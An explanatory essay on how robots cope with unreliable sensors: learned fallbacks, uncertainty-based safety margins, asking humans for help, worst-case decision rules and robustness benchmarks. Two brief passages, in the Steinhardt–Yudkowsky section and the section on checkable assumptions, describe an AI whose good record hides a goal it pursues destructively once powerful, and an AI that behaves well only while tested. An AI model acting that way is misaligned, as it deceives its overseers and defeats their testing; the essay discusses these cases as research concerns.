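*PROOF*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes a four-legged robot that can walk with or without its camera. A depth camera at the front measures the ground ahead, so the robot can climb platforms and jump gaps. If the depth images become unreliable, the robot stops using them and walks by body sensing alone (its joint angles and speeds, its rotation and the direction of gravity). It then detects a step only when a foot touches it, but dirt on the lens doesn't affect how it walks.

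Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the robot in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a "teacher" network learned to walk by trial and error, with rewards for following the commanded speed. The simulator gave it readings from the robot's body sensors and an accurate map of the nearby ground. On ordinary terrain, such as slopes and stairs, the researchers withheld the map in 40% of attempts, so the teacher also had to learn to walk without it. They never withheld it at gaps, beams or high platforms, which a robot cannot cross blind.

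In the second stage, a "student" network learned to imitate the teacher using depth images instead of the map. The simulator occasionally corrupted the images for 0.1 to 5 seconds by blocking the whole frame, adding noise or pasting in rectangles. During these periods, the student was trained to copy the teacher's behavior without the map, so it learned a particular way of walking for when its camera was useless.

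The student also learned to estimate its own error. Inside the teacher, the map becomes a list of 64 numbers, which the student tries to reproduce from its pictures. For each number $z$ it outputs an estimate $\hat z$ and an uncertainty $\ell$, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z-\hat z)^2 e^{-\ell} + \ell\right]$$

For a given error, this is lowest when $\ell = \ln (z-\hat z)^2$. The best $\ell$ is therefore the logarithm of the squared error the student should expect, and it is higher when the picture gives little information about the ground.

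High uncertainty alone would be a poor trigger, because it also rose in the middle of a jump, when the camera was working normally but the edge of the gap had left its view. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another small network, the gate, to combine the uncertainty with the body readings and the terrain estimate. They trained it to give a score of 1 for clean pictures and 0 for damaged ones. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, and a closed gate opens when it reaches 0.8.

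The gate is always fully open or fully closed. The teacher had always received either the whole map or none of it, so a doubtful picture given half weight would itself have been an unfamiliar input to the part of the network that controls the legs.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested what each part contributed by comparing the full system with two reduced versions under strong image damage. Each version made 100 attempts on each of five medium-difficulty terrains.

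| Terrain | No learned fallback | Fallback, no gate | Fallback and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill slope | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill slope | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Stairs up | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Stairs down | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The learned fallback raised average success from zero to 85%, and the gate added another 14 percentage points. The version that never succeeded was the same as the full system except that its teacher had always had the map. Detecting the damage presumably didn't help this version, because it had never learned to walk without the map. The version without a gate did well because the student had learned to output values near zero for damaged pictures, which is nearly the same as switching the camera off. However, these small values could still disturb the robot's steps.

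These simulated tests used stronger forms of the same three kinds of damage as the training. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried other kinds. They covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it or waved a mirror in front of it. In software, they blurred the depth images, blanked them or added noise. For each kind of damage, the robot made five attempts at each of three commanded speeds, both on flat ground and on stairs. It succeeded in 173 of 180 attempts, though a third of the attempts only required it to stay in place. All seven failures happened on stairs, five of them in the ten attempts that required climbing with blurred images.

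The blur mixed each picture with earlier ones, so the result can still look like stairs, with the steps in the wrong place. This may make it harder to recognise as damaged than a black frame. The gate is also less reliable with unfamiliar damage. In simulation, it missed 24% of the time steps with two kinds of damage absent from training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the gate closed during the failures on the stairs, and they ran these hardware tests only with the full system, so the results cannot show how much the fallback contributed on the real robot.

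### Safety margins that widen with uncertainty

A robot can also become more cautious by degrees. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) keep the robot's normal controller but make it stay further from obstacles as its perception becomes less certain. The method uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For an obstacle of radius $r$ at distance $d$, they use

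$$h = |\alpha| - \arcsin(r/d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. A positive $h$ means that the robot is not pointing at any part of the obstacle. A safety filter checks each command from the normal controller and changes it as little as possible to keep $h$ from falling below zero.

A perception error can make this calculation wrong. An obstacle with a radius of 1 metre, 2 metres away, extends 30° to either side of its centre. If the network estimates the distance as 4 metres, the obstacle appears to extend only about 14°. A heading 20° from the centre then looks safe but leads into the obstacle.

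Yun and Azizan allow for such errors with a margin. Before use, they run the network on labelled data and find the largest ratio $\varphi$ of its actual error to its estimated uncertainty. In use, they multiply $\varphi$ by the uncertainty of the current reading to get the margin. If $\varphi$ is 0.05 metres per unit of uncertainty, the margin is 0.2 metres at an uncertainty of 4 and 2 metres at an uncertainty of 40.

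The method was tested on a simulated car whose perception network had been trained only on small round obstacles. The test obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars. The car made 1,000 runs with each version of the safety filter.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for perception error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
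| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

SCOD adds an uncertainty estimate to a single trained network. The ensemble distinguished unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones better than SCOD did, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.956, but the car that used the ensemble got stuck in two thirds of its runs. The ensemble's uncertainty rose so sharply for unfamiliar obstacles that the margins left the car no way past. This supports Sinha and colleagues' argument, because choosing the monitor by its detection score alone would have produced the less useful car.

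No collisions occurred in the experiments, but the method does not guarantee this. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle lay within the calculated margin only 21% of the time. The margin also depends on the single worst example in the calibration data, so Yun and Azizan remove outliers first. When they kept the outliers, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot had to avoid an unfamiliar obstacle in fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it. But this robot had no destination to reach, so the test does not show whether it could still do any work with the margin.

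### Choosing a fallback while moving

When a drone can no longer land where it planned, the best fallback depends on what is around it. Large language models can compare the options, but slowly. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that addresses this delay.

AESOP's fast stage turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from earlier normal flights. This takes about a twentieth of a second on the drone's computer. If none of those is similar, a slower stage uses a language model to decide whether the scene is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared fallbacks to use, such as landing in a field. In a test with a real drone, the fast stage flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, the language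 model classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

In the same setup, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 8 metres in the first case and 47 in the second, and by then it may have passed the field. AESOP therefore keeps a complete flight plan ready for each fallback. It requires all the plans to begin with the same movements for as long as the answer might take, so that the drone can still carry out whichever fallback the model chooses. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits.

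The drone reached the chosen landing place in all 500 simulated scenarios. A version that planned fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that began planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures measure only whether the drone reached the place the model chose, and that choice could be wrong. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones.

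FORTRESS, the system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), runs its slow model queries before any alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places for the drone, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists about ten kinds of hazard, such as high temperature or nearby people. Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone already has the results stored and needs about 1.3 seconds to plan a safe path.

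The hazard list lets the robot respond to combinations of things that are harmless on their own. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS could distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. Its average accuracy over safe and unsafe scenes was 90% with the best of three embedding models, but 66% and 73% with the other two.

AESOP and FORTRESS mainly deal with strange scenes seen through a working camera. A dirty lens is a harder case, because the robot needs the same camera to describe the scene and find somewhere to land. In the hardware test of FORTRESS, external motion-capture sensors tracked the drone's position, but a drone over a real city would have to work out its own position. Preparing landing places in advance should still help if the lens gets dirty later, since the stored positions come from clear pictures.

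### Asking a person

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that robots should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. No training can cover every situation, because the world keeps changing, and training data can leave the right action undecided. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop cannot tell from its training whether it may break a vase that now stands there. Somebody has to supply the missing information. Constant supervision would take too many people, and they would often react too late, so the robot has to ask. Until help arrives, Plaut wants it to do nothing or follow a safe fallback.

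The corridor robot could call for help as a third action. Suppose a call carries a penalty of 0.5 and the person who answers always decides correctly. With the other penalties unchanged, calling has the lowest expected penalty when the estimated chance of a block is between 0.5% and 50%. With a clean sensor, this range corresponds to readings between about 0.68 and 2.

If the robot still uses its old formula when the sensor is dirty, the option to call helps very little. It reduces the share of obstacles the robot hits from 12.5% to about 9%. Those obstacles produce readings below 0.68, so the robot drives into them without asking. Preventing most of these collisions requires a trigger for the call other than the classifier's own confidence, such as a check at the dock.

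Plaut's experiments also show how hard it is to know when to ask for help. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to run to the right-hand wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. Plaut's team let the agent hand control to an expert and compared several rules for when to do so. The best two were asking when confidence in the next move was low and asking with a fixed random chance at every step. More complex detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking at random at every step worked because the level ended once the agent found the coin, so an agent that had gone to the wrong place had more steps in which to ask. This works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

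Ordinary learning algorithms try every action, which is unacceptable if one of them causes permanent damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can avoid this by asking a mentor for help. The number of questions it asks and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than time. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 900 in the next 990,000.

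The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity exactly. A dirty sensor breaks this assumption if the robot compares situations by their readings, because a reading whose meaning has changed still looks familiar, so the robot has no reason to ask for help. Plaut also describes a result for agents without a mentor, which can abstain without penalty and gradually try their trained behaviour in less familiar situations. That result assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and it would fail for the same reason.

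A person may also not respond. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) therefore requires a robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator if it fails to hand over control. Calling for help is enough as a fallback only if the robot can wait safely.

### What a fallback requires

**A safe state within reach.** A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Their emergency stop is a controlled movement into a stable standing position. Whether it works depends on the robot's posture and speed at that moment, so they start the stop from many different states in simulation and train a network to predict the probability of success:

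$$V(x) = P(\text{reaches the stable position without falling or colliding} \mid \text{state } x)$$

When $V(x)$ drops below a chosen threshold, the robot stops before it enters a state where it could no longer stop safely. The prediction holds only for that stopping movement and the task on which the network was trained. Whether a state is safe also depends on the job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is supporting a person or holding something hazardous.

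**Time to reach it.** A robot that travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to react and brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 3 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 1.25 metres, so slowing down at the first weak sign of trouble can keep a full stop possible. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for cars, which have to reach a safe state within a limited time and remain safe on the way there. The review describes one method that checks during driving that such a path always exists. It also warns that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can fail.

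A fallback needs sensing that the fault has not also damaged. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that one sensing fault can mislead both the check that permits a movement and the fallback that should follow. PROOF largely avoids this problem because its joint sensors do not depend on the camera, though a fall that breaks the camera could also damage a joint sensor.

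The corridor robot has only one sensor. If its fallback is the worst-case threshold of −0.5, it still relies on the dirty readings, and it misses many more obstacles if those readings drop further than the threshold allows for. Stopping every time works however far the readings drop, because it does not use them, but the robot then stays where it is until somebody cleans the sensor.

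## Can any rule avoid assuming something about the data?

Stopping every time assumes nothing about the corridor robot's readings, but any rule that lets the robot drive on after some readings assumes something about what they mean. To find a worst-case rule, the designer only has to list the possible sensor conditions, without saying how likely each one is, so supporters say these rules assume less than their rivals. But the resulting rule is the same one a designer would choose if they thought the sensor was dirty about 18% of the time.

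### The prior behind the worst-case rule

If a designer gives dirt a probability $q$, the threshold with the lowest average loss falls as $q$ rises. It is 0.14 when $q$ is 5%, and it reaches the worst-case threshold of −0.5 when $q$ is about 18%. At −0.5, lowering the threshold slightly raises the loss with a clean sensor at a rate of 0.175 per unit and reduces the loss with a dirty sensor at a rate of 0.816 per unit. The threshold is the best one when these effects cancel:

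$$(1-q)\cdot 0.175 = q\cdot 0.816, \qquad q \approx 0.18$$

| Probability of dirt | Best threshold | Average loss with that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 18% | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| 50% | −0.97 | 0.28 |
| 100% | −1.15 | 0.14 |

The loss in the last column peaks at a probability of 18%. Near 0% or 100%, the designer is nearly certain of the sensor condition and can choose a threshold to suit it. Statisticians call 18% the least favourable prior because even the best threshold does worse there than at any other probability.

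In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove that this is no coincidence. They describe a game in which an imaginary opponent, Nature, picks a probability distribution from a given family, and the decision maker picks an action and incurs the expected loss. In the corridor, Nature picks the probability of dirt and the designer picks the rule. A dirt probability of 18% and a threshold of −0.5 form a saddle-point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. The designer can't lower the expected loss by moving the threshold, and Nature can't raise it by changing the probability, because the rule's expected loss is 0.35 in both conditions.

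At any saddle-point, the worst-case action is also the best action for Nature's distribution, and no other distribution in the family gives the decision maker a higher loss when they choose the best action for it. Grünwald and Dawid show that a saddle-point exists under fairly mild conditions. For example, one exists when there are finitely many possible outcomes, the losses are bounded, the family contains every mixture of its members, and both the family and the set of achievable losses include their limits.

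Adopting the least favourable prior doesn't always give the protection of the worst-case rule. In one of their examples, the task is to guess between two outcomes, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The least favourable prior is 50-50. Under that prior, every way of guessing is equally good, but only guessing at random with equal chances keeps the expected loss at one half whichever outcome occurs.

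The 18% depends on the penalty for a collision, not on how often the lens gets dirty. If the penalty were 10 instead of 100, the prior behind the worst-case rule would be 32%. A designer can use the rule without believing that either figure is the true probability of a dirty lens.

### Where the list of conditions comes from

Grünwald and Dawid take the family of distributions as given, and their decision maker is willing to assume that it contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, the theorem is of no use. They also decline to recommend worst-case reasoning, which they say has problems of its own.

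The corridor robot's worst-case rule can depend heavily on which conditions the designer lists. Adding a lighter layer of dirt, which lowers the readings by 1, does not change the rule. The rule loses only 0.17 in that condition, so the least favourable prior gives it no weight. Adding a drop of 3 changes the threshold to about −1.4. The new least favourable prior gives 94% to a clean sensor, 6% to a drop of 3, and zero to the drop of 2 that the old rule was designed around. A designer who refuses to say how likely each condition is therefore still determines the rule by choosing which conditions to list as possible.

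Putting every conceivable world on the list doesn't work either. A reader commenting on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012), an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, points out that some conceivable world ends in disaster whatever one does. If that world is on the list, every action has the same worst case, so comparing worst cases can't help choose between them. Another commenter explains that "worst case" means the worst case under the assumptions already built into the algorithm.

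Some researchers try to combine a list with probabilities. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Vanessa Kosoy describes agents that work with a convex set of possible environments instead of a single prior. Such an agent can be guaranteed a minimum expected utility as long as the true environment is in the set, whereas Kosoy considers guarantees for an arbitrary environment very hard to get. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes searching for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible given the data, and using them to reject dangerous actions. A corridor robot built this way would guard against dirt until its readings made dirt implausible, but it would have no protection against a condition missing from its hypotheses.

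### A guarantee for any sequence of data

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, argues that some methods need no assumption about how the data arise. "Frequentist" usually describes methods that have performance guarantees and don't require a prior, though Steinhardt uses it for everything that isn't Bayesian. His main example is online learning, in which a learner repeatedly makes a decision and then finds out what the right one was.

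Suppose someone who knows nothing about horses hears the advice of $N$ people before each race. They start by giving every adviser the same weight. After each race they reduce each adviser's weight, by more the more that adviser's bet lost. In the next race they follow one adviser at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. Their regret is their own average loss minus that of the single best adviser over the same races. For losses between 0 and 1, a suitable choice of how fast to reduce the weights guarantees that, on average over the random choices,

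$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of races and $\ln N$ is the natural logarithm of the number of advisers. The bound holds even if an opponent who knows the method fixes the results. It also grows very slowly with $N$. A billion advisers require only 4.5 times as many races as a hundred.

The guarantee is so general because it only limits how much worse the learner does than its best adviser. If all the advisers are bad, the learner will do about as badly as the best of them.

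### Could a robot survive the learning?

Let the advisers be 100 candidate thresholds for the corridor robot. Its losses go up to 100, so the bound has to be multiplied by 100. Getting within 0.5 of the best threshold then takes

$$T = \frac{100^2 \cdot \ln 100}{2 \cdot 0.5^2} \approx 92{,}000$$

decisions, and the robot needs feedback after every one. If the best threshold loses 0.14 per decision, the robot is now guaranteed to have lost no more than 0.64, which is worse than the 0.5 it would have lost by never moving. A guarantee as good as standing still takes nearly 180,000 decisions. Over the first 92,000, the bound allows an extra loss of 46,000, the equivalent of 460 collisions.

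These figures are pessimistic, since dirt does not respond to the robot's choices. One commenter on the essay objects to planning as if "the universe hates us and wants us to suffer". A standard refinement of the bound gives much better figures when the best candidate loses little. With a best loss of 0.14, it takes about 1,900 decisions to get within 0.5, and the extra loss is at most equal to nearly ten collisions. That would be acceptable for a cheap robot with a rubber bumper, but not for a car.

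Getting the feedback is also a problem. To learn the loss each of the 100 thresholds would have caused, the robot must find out whether the way was blocked even when it stopped, so someone has to go and check. If the designer assumes that dirt shifts every reading by the same amount, a few dozen readings with known answers are enough to estimate the shift. Without that assumption, the guarantee requires thousands of such readings.

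Regret also compares the robot with the best single threshold for the whole period. If the sensor is clean for half the time and dirty for the other half, that threshold loses 0.28 per decision, twice as much as a robot that changes its threshold when the dirt arrives. The designer can add the $100 \cdot 100 \cdot T$ candidates that change threshold once, at any moment, but getting within 0.5 of the best then takes about 444,000 decisions. If the candidates include every possible sequence of stopping and driving, $N$ is $2^T$ and the bound stays at 59 per decision however long the robot learns, which is more than the 50 it would lose by driving blindly down every corridor. Another commenter raises this general problem, and Steinhardt agrees that progress requires some assumption about structure.

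### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on changes of context

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay's comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of reasoning, so whenever a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. The 18% prior is such an explanation. Steinhardt's essay already contains an answer, which is that worst-case reasoning leads to a definite choice, whereas knowing that every good rule matches some prior doesn't help anyone choose the prior.

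Yudkowsky's more serious objection is to guarantees based on past behaviour. He imagines an AI that has always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny smiley faces instead. Its good record did not reveal this risk, because it had never been in a situation where producing smiles and making people happy required different actions. The corridor robot has the same problem on a small scale, since its record with a clean sensor does not show how it will perform with a dirty one.

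Steinhardt considers the smile example too vague to test any method. He also thinks that an agent with roughly human intelligence would cope with changes of context. A commenter replies that humans make mistakes because of such changes all the time. Current robots don't cope well, as π0.5's failures with a slightly turned wrist camera showed.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt propose more similar remedies than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky would have the system recognise when its data fit more than one goal and ask its programmers which one they intend. Steinhardt would add a "query programmer" action to online learning, with a small fixed penalty for each use, so that the system asks while it is unsure and gradually stops asking. Both admit that their proposals are only sketches.

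The corridor robot shows what Yudkowsky's version requires. As before, calling for help is better than driving on once the chance of a block exceeds 0.5%. After a reading of 0, a robot whose model leaves out dirt puts that chance at 0.03% and drives on. A robot that gives dirt a probability of 5% puts the chance of a block at 0.74% and calls for help. With a dirty sensor, this second robot hits 1.4% of obstacles, compared with about 9% for the first. But it also calls for help at more than half of all clear corridors, even when its sensor is clean. If dirt lowers the readings by 3, a possibility its model doesn't include, it still hits 12% of obstacles. Asking about ambiguity therefore works only when the designer has given the robot some way to represent that ambiguity.

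In his last point in the exchange, Steinhardt concedes that both sides have to make assumptions. If we make none at all, he writes, "we're completely screwed", because moving any speck of dust might blow up the universe. A Bayesian gives that possibility a low prior probability, but Steinhardt thinks this hides the problem without solving it.

### What no learner can do

If a robot's sensor may change in any way, unlabelled data alone can't show which readings mean that a corridor is blocked. Suppose, for example, that half the corridors are blocked and the robot's readings form two equal peaks, at 0 and 4. The sensor may be working normally, with clear corridors at 0 and blocked ones at 4. Or a fault may have turned each reading $x$ into $4-x$, so that blocked corridors are at 0 and clear ones at 4. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more of them won't help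 the robot tell which case it is in.

If the chance of a block at some reading is $p$ with the normal sensor, it is $1-p$ with the reversed one. Averaged over the two cases, the expected loss at that reading is 50 for driving on and 0.5 for stopping. This is true of every reading, so no rule, however it adapts, can have an expected loss below 0.5 in both cases. The robot can do no better than stand still unless it has labels, a reference reading, or a designer willing to rule out reversed sensors.

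Labels solve the problem completely only if the robot can get enough of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but must avoid catastrophes, defined as irreparable errors. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

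Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and in those the agent picks the risky action about half the time. If that action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, the risks add up to about 11 expected catastrophes. The agent's chance of making all million decisions without a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

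The result changes if lessons carry over between similar inputs, as in the proof described earlier, and the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is not too complex. The total risk beyond the mentor's own and the share of decisions that require asking the mentor then both shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows. But the decline can be slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million decisions allows 100,000 questions when the input is a single number and about 720,000 when it consists of ten numbers, and a camera image consists of far more.

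Plaut and colleagues, in their later paper, call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell which is which. They group the solutions by what each assumes. Most of learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Other work assumes that the agent knows enough in advance to avoid the bad action, and a third group of papers assumes that it can ask someone for help. Ordinary regret bounds belong to the first group, because they let good driving later make up for a crash now.

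### Assumptions that someone can check

In a 2012 essay, Steinhardt compares the assumptions behind Bayesian and frequentist methods. A Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior and concludes that no other method will do better on average. A frequentist assumes that at least one candidate model has a small error and concludes that the method's error will be only slightly larger. Steinhardt recommends the Bayesian approach when a good prior is available and average performance is good enough. For software that many people will use, he prefers a guarantee based on a few assumptions that users can easily check.

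For a robot, this last point matters more than the choice of school. To test whether dirt lowers the readings by more than 2, an engineer can dirty some lenses and measure a board at a known distance. Finding out whether sensors are dirty 5% of the time takes maintenance records from many robots in similar buildings. If the robot corrects its readings by their average, it has to assume that half of all corridors are blocked, and nobody can check that from the readings alone.

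Bayesians can also check their assumptions. In the comments on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a later dialogue about the same dispute, the statistician Radford Neal describes choosing a prior, computing its predictions, comparing them with one's actual beliefs and with new data, and revising the prior if the predictions look wrong. One participant in the dialogue warns that tests are not enough for an AI system that might behave well only while people are testing it. A track test of a dirty camera is better evidence than a test of such an AI, because the dirt has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing the camera.

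The assumptions also differ in how much harm they do when they are wrong. If dirt turns out to be present 18% of the time rather than 5%, the Bayesian rule loses a tolerable 0.47 per decision when it could have lost 0.35. An unforeseen drop of 3 causes a far greater loss under either rule, because it sends the robot into obstacles. An assumption that keeps the robot moving therefore needs much better evidence than one that makes it stop. The corridor robot could meet that standard by measuring its offset each time it charges, driving by the worst-case rule while the drop is clearly less than 2, and staying at the dock when it isn't.

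## Does varied training protect against sensor changes nobody foresaw?

The corridor robot measures its offset at the dock, which protects it against that fault, but sensors fail in many other ways, and engineers cannot prepare for each one separately. Many engineers train a robot on a wide range of disturbances and hope that this also prepares it for those they left out.

In the corridor example, varied training partly protects against sensor changes nobody foresaw. A designer who expects dirt to lower the readings by up to 2 chooses a threshold of −0.5. The table compares that rule with the original one when the sensor changes in other ways.

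| Change to the sensor | Loss, stop above 0.85 | Loss, stop above −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings drop by 2 (the change the designer expected) | 6.25 | 0.35 |
| Readings drop by 3 | 22 | 3.3 |
| Noise doubles | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Readings shrink by half | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Readings stick at −1 | 50 | 50 |

Dirt makes some obstacles give low readings, so preparing for it also helps when a drop of 3, extra noise or a weaker signal has the same effect. It doesn't help when the sensor is stuck at −1, because the reading no longer depends on the corridor. Nobody can work out such a table on paper for a network that takes in whole camera images, so researchers have to test how far the protection extends.

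### How much current robots lose

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 simulated household tasks. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time, each at three strengths. Ten affect what the cameras see, and the others affect the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movements or the objects around it. Each model made 200 undisturbed attempts and 13,200 disturbed ones.

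| Model | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% |

The best and worst models are the same in both columns, but for the models in between, undisturbed success poorly predicts success under disturbance. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both score 95% undisturbed but differ by almost 8 points when disturbed.

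Hiding 10%, 20% or 40% of the picture did the most harm. On average, the models kept 33% of their usual success, and none kept more than 44%. Errors in the reported position of the gripper did the next most harm, with the models keeping 39% on average. Robots therefore can't always rely on their body sensors the way the four-legged robot in PROOF does when its camera fails. TBD-VLA coped well with blurred images but kept only 0.5% of its usual success when the position readings were missing completely.

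Motion blur affected the models very differently. UniVLA kept 2% of its success and the best model kept 69%. π0.5 kept 67% with the mildest blur, 36% with the middle one and 0.5% with the strongest, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. It is odd that TBD-VLA lost a third of its success to mild blur and nothing more to strong blur, and part of that loss may come from the test set-up. Chen and colleagues' mildest blur is five pixels wide. In Guo and colleagues' tests of RobustVLA, a blur of the same width lowered the success of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, only from 96.0% to 93.7%. The models and the type of blur differ, so this is only a hint, but I would trust Chen and colleagues' comparisons between models more than the size of the losses they report.

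Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LIBERO-Plus*, using ten models and seven kinds of change. Moving the outside camera and starting the robot arm from a different position lowered performance the most. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Different starting position | Blurred or foggy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 76.7% |
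| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 51.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 75.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 25.3% |

Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some of them put the camera at twice its usual distance.

The first two rows show how much a wrist camera helps. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, and three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. With both images black, success fell to almost zero. The wrist camera helps because it still works when the outside camera changes. But π0.5 did badly when its wrist camera was turned.

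Changes also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. If moving the camera leaves 60% of a robot's successes and blur leaves 80%, both together should leave 48%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found fewer successes than this calculation predicts. A fall that knocks a camera out of place and scratches its lens could therefore be worse than separate tests of each fault suggest.

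### Training on the disturbances

Fei and colleagues then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on changed scenes. They replayed the movements from recorded demonstrations in scenes with a moved camera, a damaged image, different lighting, new textures, extra objects or a reworded instruction. They kept the attempts that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 recordings. Replaying works for sensor changes because they don't alter which movement is right.

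Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and with a damaged image from 78.6% to 89.3%. The tests used new settings for types of change that were already included in training, although Fei and colleagues describe the test conditions as unseen. For example, the camera angles in the test differed from those in training by 5°, and the model had trained with moved cameras thousands of times.

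The training data did not include different starting positions, probably because a replayed movement would then end in the wrong place. With a new starting position, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training removed 84% of the failures with a moved camera, half of those with a damaged image, and 11% of those with a new starting position. Comparing the last figure with the others is a little unfair, because a new starting position, unlike a sensor change, requires different movements.

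RobustVLA allows a cleaner comparison. Besides training the model on disturbed inputs, Guo and colleagues prepare it for errors in its movements. For each demonstrated movement, the training program searches for the small error that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model with that error included. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{undisturbed}} + L_{\text{input}} + L_{\text{movement}}$$

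Guo and colleagues also trained versions that left out either the second or the third term. Each version was then tested on one family of disturbances it had not seen in training. Averaging their results by family gives these success rates.

| Training added to π0 | Six image disturbances | Five movement errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 44.5% |
| Disturbed inputs only | 87.0% | 48.5% |
| Movement errors only | 62.0% | 52.8% |
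| Both | 90.0% | 53.3% |

Training on disturbed inputs raised success with disturbed images by 24 points, while training on movement errors did not raise it. Guo and colleagues argue that robustness in one area can benefit others, citing dead pixels, where training on movement errors raised success from 20.8% to 40.8%. But the same training lowered success with rotated images by 9 points and with shifted images by 11. Training on disturbed inputs raised success with movement errors by 4 points. The full method raised success from 37.1% to 40.8% when the arm was pushed, a disturbance that Guo and colleagues say was not in the full method's training.

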